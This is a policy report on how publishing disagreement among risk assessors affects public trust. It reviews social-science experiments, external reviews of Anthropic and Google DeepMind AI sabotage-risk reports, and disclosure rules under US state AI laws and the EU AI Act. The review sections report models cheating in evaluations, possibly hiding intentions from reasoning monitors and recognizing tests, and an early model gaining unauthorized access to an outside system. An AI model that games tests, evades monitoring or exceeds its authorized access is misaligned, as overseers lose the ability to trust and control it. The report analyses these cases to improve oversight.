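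The table gives the combined effects across the four experiments, as values of d, compared with people who saw no sign of uncertainty.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Doubling the width of the range had surprisingly little effect. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers think the figure was less certain. In the immigration experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted the official figure less to begin with, but admitting uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

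The team then repeated the test on visitors to a BBC News article in October 2019. They saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, either alone, with the word "estimated", or with "estimated" and a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Among the 1,531 who took part, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain (d = 0.19) but did not detectably lower trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) got similar results for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

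Unlike an error in the unemployment rate, though, an error in a reactor's accident rate might hurt the person reading it. Research on environmental health risks found more mixed reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several studies, 25 to 49 percent of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. So the average effect can be near zero even when people move in opposite directions.

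### Disputes do more harm than error ranges

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. Disagreement never had a positive effect, while error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none.

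Telling people that experts disagree usually does little harm. In an earlier experiment with 2,247 Americans, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) described findings on climate change, food labeling and dangerous machinery with four kinds of uncertainty, including disagreement. The descriptions usually made no significant difference to belief, credibility or intentions. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found an effect of −0.12 for disagreement. It also found harm from technical uncertainty, so the two reviews conflict over whether error ranges are safe to publish. Both found that disagreement does some damage.

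It would be reasonable for a regulator to publish a range and leave out the dispute if its assessors were all measuring the same thing with some error. If they hold rival theories, a regulator that publishes only a range, such as 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, leaves out the most useful fact, which is that somebody could find out which theory is right.

### Incompetence, bias or a hard problem

People explain expert disagreement in different ways. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and Gregory (2015) asked Americans about disputes over 56 forecasts from seven fields. People with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were the most likely to blame the experts' incompetence. People who thought they knew more tended to blame financial or ideological bias. The most educated respondents, and those who did best on tests of reasoning, were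 the most likely to think the experts disagreed because the problem was complex or random.

In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson turned these explanations into a 17-item questionnaire. Answers fell into three groups: the scientists' competence and methods, their interests and values, and the difficulty of the subject. *Lay Americans' views of why scientists disagree with each other* (2018), an earlier survey experiment with 453 people, also found that participants did not separate self-interest from values, or incompetence from choice of method.

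Safety assessors often disagree for reasons that people have trouble telling apart. The Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies differed largely because the teams questioned their experts differently, but many readers would probably have taken the difference to mean that one team was incompetent. An assessor who thinks a risk limit is too lax is making a value judgment, but some readers will suspect that somebody is paying her. An agency that publishes only a vote leaves readers to guess why the assessors disagreed. It might do better to give the real reason, but these surveys did not test whether an explanation changes anyone's mind.

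### Who is dissenting

Who dissents also matters, though not always in the way it should. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. Each participant read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called the findings debatable. The articles varied in whether the dissenter was a specialist in the subject and whether they had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills.

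In all three groups, readers trusted the original scientist less when the dissenter was a specialist, with an effect of 0.39 among the students. The dissenter's vested interest mattered much less. The students rated the original scientist's trustworthiness at an average of 6.32 out of 10 when the dissenter had such an interest and 6.05 otherwise, while the other two groups largely ignored it. Because every article included a dissenter, the experiments cannot show how much disagreement lowers trust compared with no disagreement.

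If readers trust a company's paid specialist almost as much as a regulator's own assessor, quoting the assessor helps the company less than feared, because it could hire a specialist instead. Quoting the assessor may still help in court, where judges look at vested interests more carefully than newspaper readers do.

Official agencies can also create doubt that the evidence does not support. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, used to state on its website that vaccines are not linked to autism. In November 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, it rewrote the page to say that scientists could not rule out a link. University of Vienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* describes an experiment by Robert Böhm and colleagues with 2,989 American adults. Some read the old page, some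 the new page, and some neither. Those who read the new page thought side effects more likely, were less willing to be vaccinated, and trusted the CDC less. An administration that recruits skeptics to write an official report, as the US Energy Department did on climate, may therefore damage trust in its own agency as well as in the science. Böhm's team wants authorities to explain how real uncertainty fits with the rest of the evidence, not to hide it.

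### Telling people that experts agree

If news of dissent lowers support for a policy, news of agreement might raise it. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues set out this idea in the gateway belief model. In the model, a person who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet revises her estimate of how many do. She then becomes more convinced that the warming is real and more worried about it, which makes her more willing to support action.

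Većkalov and colleagues tested the idea on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). A message about the consensus clearly improved people's estimates of how far scientists agree (d = 0.47). It only slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists agree that climate change is a crisis made no further difference. In the model, the message affects support only indirectly, through belief and worry, so the indirect effect cannot be large when both changed so little.

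Politics can further weaken the effect of a statement that experts agree. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports a July 2014 experiment with 1,329 Americans. Party identity limited the effect of a consensus statement on Republicans who knew a lot about the subject, and making the science a political issue undermined the statement for almost everyone who identified with a party.

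These results suggest that a regulator who publishes a split vote may change what people think the experts believe without changing much else. This is hard to reconcile with Aklin and Urpelainen's finding that a little dissent reduces support. Familiarity may be one reason for the difference. The consensus messages worked better on people who had not heard them before, and by 2024 most people had heard a great deal about climate change. Few people have an opinion about the safety case for a new reactor or AI model, so a report of dissent could influence them more.

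### When trust rises and support falls

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) found that the same disclosure can improve an agency's reputation while undermining its policy. They gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague, reassuring information about a vaccine or clear information that was favorable or unfavorable. Clear unfavorable information made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that hesitancy caused by real drawbacks is "reason-based", so officials can still answer it.

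A 2022 study compared persuasive and balanced messages about vaccines and nuclear power. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, British adults trusted the balanced vaccine message no less than the persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views trusted it slightly more. The Communication Initiative reports that people who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported nuclear power more strongly than those who read the balanced one, even though they rated the information as less trustworthy.

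None of these messages described a dispute between experts, so the gain in trust may not carry over to published dissent. Lower support can also be justified. Someone who learns that nobody has tested a gas terminal's leak detectors in the cold has good reason to be less keen on licensing it, but experiments that count any drop in support as harm would count this one too.

### Doubts that come out later

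Supporters of publication argue that people lose more trust when they discover a hidden dispute than when an agency announces it. Hardly any experiments have tested this. In the closest one, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60 percent effective. The others heard that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40 percent.

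Before the bad news, both groups trusted the government's representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterward, those who had heard the confident announcement lost more trust and willingness than those who had heard the government admit uncertainty (d = 0.34 for each), even though the true figure lay outside the range the government had given.

However, the participants never learned that anyone had hidden anything. They saw new research contradict a confident official, which is less damning than a leaked memo. The cautious announcement also used softer language throughout, so it is unclear how much the range itself helped. If the reviews are right about disagreement, an agency that admits a dispute probably does itself some harm at first.

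People who already distrust officials say missing information is part of the reason. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that, of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35 percent said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of that group felt that key information had been missing. But people are not always good at explaining their own attitudes, and some may have been looking for a respectable reason for their skepticism.

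### The missing experiment on AI

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how members of the public react when told that AI safety assessors disagree. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that disagreement among AI experts contributes to the public's mixed feelings about AI, but it relies on opinion surveys, which cannot separate the effect of the disagreement from that of everything else people hear about AI.

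A few studies come close to testing this. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement raised support for AI research, though only indirectly, through beliefs and hope. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk lowered people's trust in language models as a source of health information, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI risk at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent were more worried afterward and none were less worried. But the attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so the study cannot show what effect hearing both sides had.

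Results from other fields may not transfer to AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology also predicts less about their views of AI. People who already distrust AI developers might find a published dissent reassuring because it suggests that someone independent was checking.

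An experiment could settle much of this. Five groups of participants would read a realistic news story about a regulator that licenses a powerful AI model on the advice of seven assessors. Each group's version would have different details.

| Group | First story | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only | The regulator approves the model | No further news |
| Vague agreement | All seven assessors approve and give the same wide range for the risk | No further news |
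| Bare dissent | Two of the seven object, and the estimates span the same range | No further news |
| Answered dissent | The same split, with the objectors' reasons and the regulator's reply | No further news |
| Leak | The regulator approves the model | A newspaper reveals the two objections |

All five groups would answer questions after the first story and again a week later. Comparing vague agreement with bare dissent would isolate the effect of the disagreement, because the risk is the same in both. Comparing bare dissent with the leak would test the argument about concealment and show how much more a leak reduces trust than an announcement does. A regulator needs to know that difference and the chance of a leak to judge whether disclosure would protect trust better than concealment.

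The researchers should ask participants about their trust, their support, and why they think the assessors disagreed. Most existing experiments record only what people say, so the researchers should also measure an action that costs participants a little money, such as donating part of their payment to a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Half of each group should read about a regulator that refuses the license even though two assessors think the model is safe. This would show whether dissent undermines a refusal more than an approval.

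The sample would have to be large. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, researchers need about 21/d² people in each. To detect the effect of 0.12 that Guo and colleagues found, they would need about 1,460 per group, or 7,300 in all, and twice as many to test licenses and refusals separately. Petersen and colleagues recruited almost that many.

A week is still too short to show how people react to repeated disputes. Someone who reads about a new one every few months might get used to disputes, or might stop believing the regulator altogether. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out which.

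## What has happened when AI safety reviewers disagreed in print?

Nobody has run an experiment on whether publishing disagreement among safety assessors strengthens or weakens AI regulation, but since October 2025 outside reviewers have published several detailed criticisms of AI developers' safety arguments. The reviewers have mostly accepted that the risk was low but disputed the developer's reasons for saying so. Nearly all the criticisms come from METR and concern Anthropic, which invited them. The main exception is a review of a Google DeepMind safety case by people who had little contact with the company.

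### The pilot report of October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which was already in public use. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. In their view, the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks while doing them, and probably had no consistent dangerous goals.

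Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by an internal team and one by METR. Both teams accepted the overall level of risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Models like this one write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read that text for signs of trouble. Anthropic argued that a model could hardly work out how to hide a dangerous motive without some sign of it appearing there. METR replied that a model might learn to leave such motives out without deciding to. It might also learn to recognize tests and behave well in them. METR thought this unlikely to matter much in a model as limited as Opus 4.

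METR had unusually good access and read both the unredacted report and the internal review. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for writing down bad intentions. A model penalized this way may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning instead of becoming safer. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of its report.

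This is probably the clearest correction in any of these cases. It came from a private question before publication, so a confidential reviewer could have prompted it too. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time might have settled some disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus. Publishing this way was more open than negotiating a joint text, but readers cannot tell from such a general statement which concerns the company rejected.

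The pilot also led Anthropic to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be easier to trust and monitor, but this did not end the problem. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR began its official review the next day and sent Anthropic a draft on February 25. Anthropic revised the report, and METR wrote a second review, this one of the revised text. METR published both reviews in March and advised readers to rely on the review of the original report.

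Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. But in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the reviewers marked themselves "uncertain" about one of the four claims supporting this conclusion. The claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The reviewers suspected that the model could tell when a test was artificial, and they knew of misbehavior that the tests had missed. In METR's own measurements, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

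The reviewers' other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. In one private answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

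METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence, but a company does not have it when deciding whether to release a model, and it depends on someone noticing the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January 2026 that Anthropic discovered only in August. An early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a security test that a setup error had left connected to the internet.

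That incident happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But Anthropic had missed it in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which shows that a clean record can mean nobody has looked in the right place. Staff found it after gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed a problem before the reviewers had read anything.

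### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's harshest review, published in May 2026, covered one section of the first Risk Report that Anthropic issued under its current policy. The section dealt with AI that automates research, which could greatly speed up the development of weapons or of AI itself. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of even the company's entry-level researchers.

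Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of its ability to automate R&D, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 49 percent would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

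The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey began with a statement that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could answer accurately anyway, because its randomized trials had shown that software developers find it hard to estimate AI's effect on their work.

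At first, three of the 16 participants said the replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

Following up with only one side can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose a fifth of people change their answer whenever a colleague asks about it. Asking all 16 again would, on average, turn one of the five worrying answers into a reassuring one and about two of the eleven reassuring answers into worrying ones. Asking just the five again can lower the number of worrying answers but can't raise it.

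METR had complained in March that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the survey's result. During the next review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, because this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not answer. The difference is small, but no outside reader could have discovered it, and METR learned of it only in its second review of a report that used the survey.

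METR's more important objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation. METR answered that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could speed up enormously even with humans still choosing the direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have settled whether such a speedup was possible.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. A regulator deciding before the model's release would have lacked those months of experience and might have received a full dissent instead of a partial one. The review also came too late to help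 with Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover.

METR again published two versions. In the updated one, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the statement about the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 percent.

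### How much the revisions removed

METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it is likely to change the report's main conclusion. It raised no critical issues in any of the three reviews. The table shows how many other issues remained after Anthropic's revisions.

| Report under review | Issues before revision | Issues after revision |
|---|---|---|
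| Pilot report on Opus 4 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Section on automated research | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

For the pilot, METR published only the earlier totals, and some of the remaining issues were new. In 2026 it published both versions, so readers could see the disagreements that a finished review normally leaves out. For example, they could see that METR had dropped its complaint that Anthropic's main argument for expecting no dangerous goals covered only one stage of training. METR dropped other complaints because Anthropic explained something privately, and readers must trust METR's judgment that those explanations were good.

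Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if none had appeared. Neither the reviewers nor Anthropic reported that a disagreement had changed whether a model stayed in use. The reviews did improve the reports and, after the pilot, some of Anthropic's training practices.

### Google DeepMind's premise about stealth

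The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case relied on published documents, apart from a clarification of the company's main claim before they started. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use when their review appeared in April 2026, and they could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the model's release or was only a research exercise.

Google DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form:

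1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as the most skilled humans' and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So the model cannot cause severe harm in this way.

If the first step is wrong, a model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses two accidents to challenge that step. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without exceptional stealth.

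The CrowdStrike example is the stronger one. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half that amount of money. Both cases were also accidents, while Google DeepMind was writing about a model that pursues its own goals. The company could reply that such a model would have to conceal its purpose until somebody accepted the change. But the model might need to do so only once and briefly, which is much easier than remaining undetected for months. The reviewers therefore had good reason to call the premise unproven, though they did not show that it was false.

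They were less critical of the second step. They judged that the company's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

Several of the Google DeepMind reviewers' objections were about missing information. For example, the company had not defined severe harm or said which employees would use the model and for what. METR could often settle such points by asking Anthropic, but the Google DeepMind reviewers had to fill the gaps themselves, so some of their criticisms may have had simple answers. They did not report any changes the company made in response, though they had so little contact with it that they might not have known of any.

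### When Anthropic must get a review

The latest version of Anthropic's scaling policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who have reason to be candid. An unsuitable choice, in its example, would be a team whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at the company. Since April 2026, Anthropic's oversight trust has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

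The reviewer must explain any "areas of disagreement" and assess whether the report gives enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and how to reduce the risks further. The reviewer must also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they affect any of the disagreements. The policy guarantees that reviewers can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

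A full review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that outsiders could not tell whether they agree with it. The trust can request a review at any other time, but that review may be private.

The threshold requires either that a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic itself judges whether the threshold has been crossed, which was the subject of the next dispute.

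### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. Anthropic seems not to have requested a formal external review, and its policy apparently did not require one. The report includes a review of the misalignment section by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own AI and so not an independent reviewer.

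METR later reviewed two sections. Its October review of the misalignment section was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the November review of the section on automated research, METR also received extensive private data. By then a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic had announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

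With this access, METR could compare Anthropic's public report with its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

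Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to the limit. METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's rules, a developer that judges itself just below a threshold does not have to undergo the review that might show it had crossed. METR could examine the question only because Anthropic allowed a review that its policy did not require.

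The greater access came with substantial redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, by contrast, the redacted material had had little influence on METR's conclusions. An outside engineer would have had much less evidence for checking the November findings.

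But the terms for reviewers may be improving. Anthropic had kept the right to veto the October review. This seems to conflict with the policy's promise of freedom to publish, unless the company did not count that review as a formal one. For the November review, METR mentions only Anthropic's right to redact non-public information, and METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had used it.

### Reactions, and reviews of other developers

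News coverage of the November findings was mostly about speed. The ABC News headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), left out METR's view that the risk was low and the dispute over the threshold. In the article's summary, ABC News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. According to Brinsa, METR's judgment was narrower. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which exclude much of what AI systems do.

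A brief summary can report a partial dissent without distorting it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed a section on the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". But Mowshowitz's readers follow AI closely, and most people will see only the news headline. No regulator seems to have acted publicly on any of these reviews, and nobody seems to have polled the public about them.

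Comparable disputes at other developers are hard to find. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But this was METR's own assessment of the four companies, whereas in its Anthropic reviews it responded claim by claim to an argument the developer had published. No outside reviewer seems to have published a similar critique of a risk report by OpenAI or Meta.

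## What AI laws require to be published, and where dissent fits

METR was able to publish its disagreements with Anthropic because Anthropic allowed it. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest AI developers to disclose certain information, or soon will. None of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to reveal that an outside evaluator disagreed with it. The EU's rules come closer, but the disclosures they require go mostly to officials rather than the public.

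### What is in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the third state law of this kind. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audits don't start until 2028.

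The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission could begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026, by demanding information, accessing models or recalling them. The Commission's page *GPAI code of practice* says developers of the most advanced models can comply by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that don't sign the Code must show compliance another way.

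The state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

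### What developers must write, and for whom

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

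The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services documents that the public cannot get through a records request. It sends a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

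The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's wording but is stricter in places. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks and to report an incident within 72 hours.

Illinois adds an annual audit by an outside firm. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from developer-written documents to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid it from taking notes or making copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within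 30 days of receiving it.

Officials also get the redacted copy. The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, but the audit section doesn't entitle them to one.

The Illinois auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any "material deviations" and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe. Only the lead auditor certifies the results, and the report does not have to mention disagreements within the audit team.

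The EU's Code requires much more, but most of it goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must give the office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead. The developer also includes any available reports from those evaluators but does not have to endorse them.

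The AI Office sees all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Under the rule reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary has to give the results in broad terms and describe the safeguards, but it does not have to mention that an evaluator disagreed.

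### One objection under four sets of rules

Suppose a company covered by all four regimes plans to release a model on March 1, 2028. It has tested whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack and concluded the risk is low. An outside evaluator reviews the tests under contract and responds that the conclusion is unsupported, because each novice had only an hour with the model and a real attacker could spend months with it. She thinks the risk is probably low but says nobody has shown that it is. The company releases the model.

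| Rules | Who has to learn of her objection | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody outside the company | Never | Nothing, unless they hear of it some other way |
| New York | Nobody outside the company | Never | The same |
| Illinois | The auditor, if her letter is relevant to the audit | Possibly not until 2029 | Report a breach of the law, if there was one |
| EU Code | The AI Office | By the release date, in most cases | Demand information, examine the model or recall it |

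In California, the company might write that an independent evaluator had spent three weeks reviewing its tests. That would be true, but most readers would assume she had agreed. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general could argue that the company had misled the public by leaving out her conclusion. The company would reply with a defense the law allows, that it had acted in good faith and its statement was reasonable. If it lost, it would pay at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

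The company would face more legal risk if its framework had promised to resolve evaluators' objections before a release, because the law penalizes developers that don't follow their frameworks. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. New York's requirement for detail may make it a little harder to keep promises vague.

She could write to the attorney general if her contract allows it. But California's whistleblower rules protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and she is not an employee. Someone on the company's safety team who agreed with her would be better placed, though perhaps only slightly. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the transparency law. An employee who thinks the risk is probably low but the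 evidence is poor may not meet either test.

That employee could also use the anonymous internal channel California requires large developers to provide. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the complaint every quarter with its directors and officers, except any accused in it. So the board might learn of the objection from a complaint after the release, without ever having seen the evaluator's letter. New York's final law has neither protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill closely followed California's rules and also covered only employees.

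The Illinois auditor might come across her letter while checking how the company uses outside assessors. But the company could wait until late 2028 to hire its auditor, so the public might see nothing until 2029. The auditor would then have to decide whether ignoring the letter broke the law, which it might have if the framework promised not to ignore such letters. The section that auditors check also bans misleading statements, so a thorough auditor could compare the company's public summary with what the evaluator wrote, though another might only confirm that the company had published a summary.

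An official would be likely to hear of the objection promptly only under the EU's Code. The company can send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. But it must send an interim version without delay that explains how the evaluator's input affected the decision. If the office found the company's reasons weak, it could investigate.

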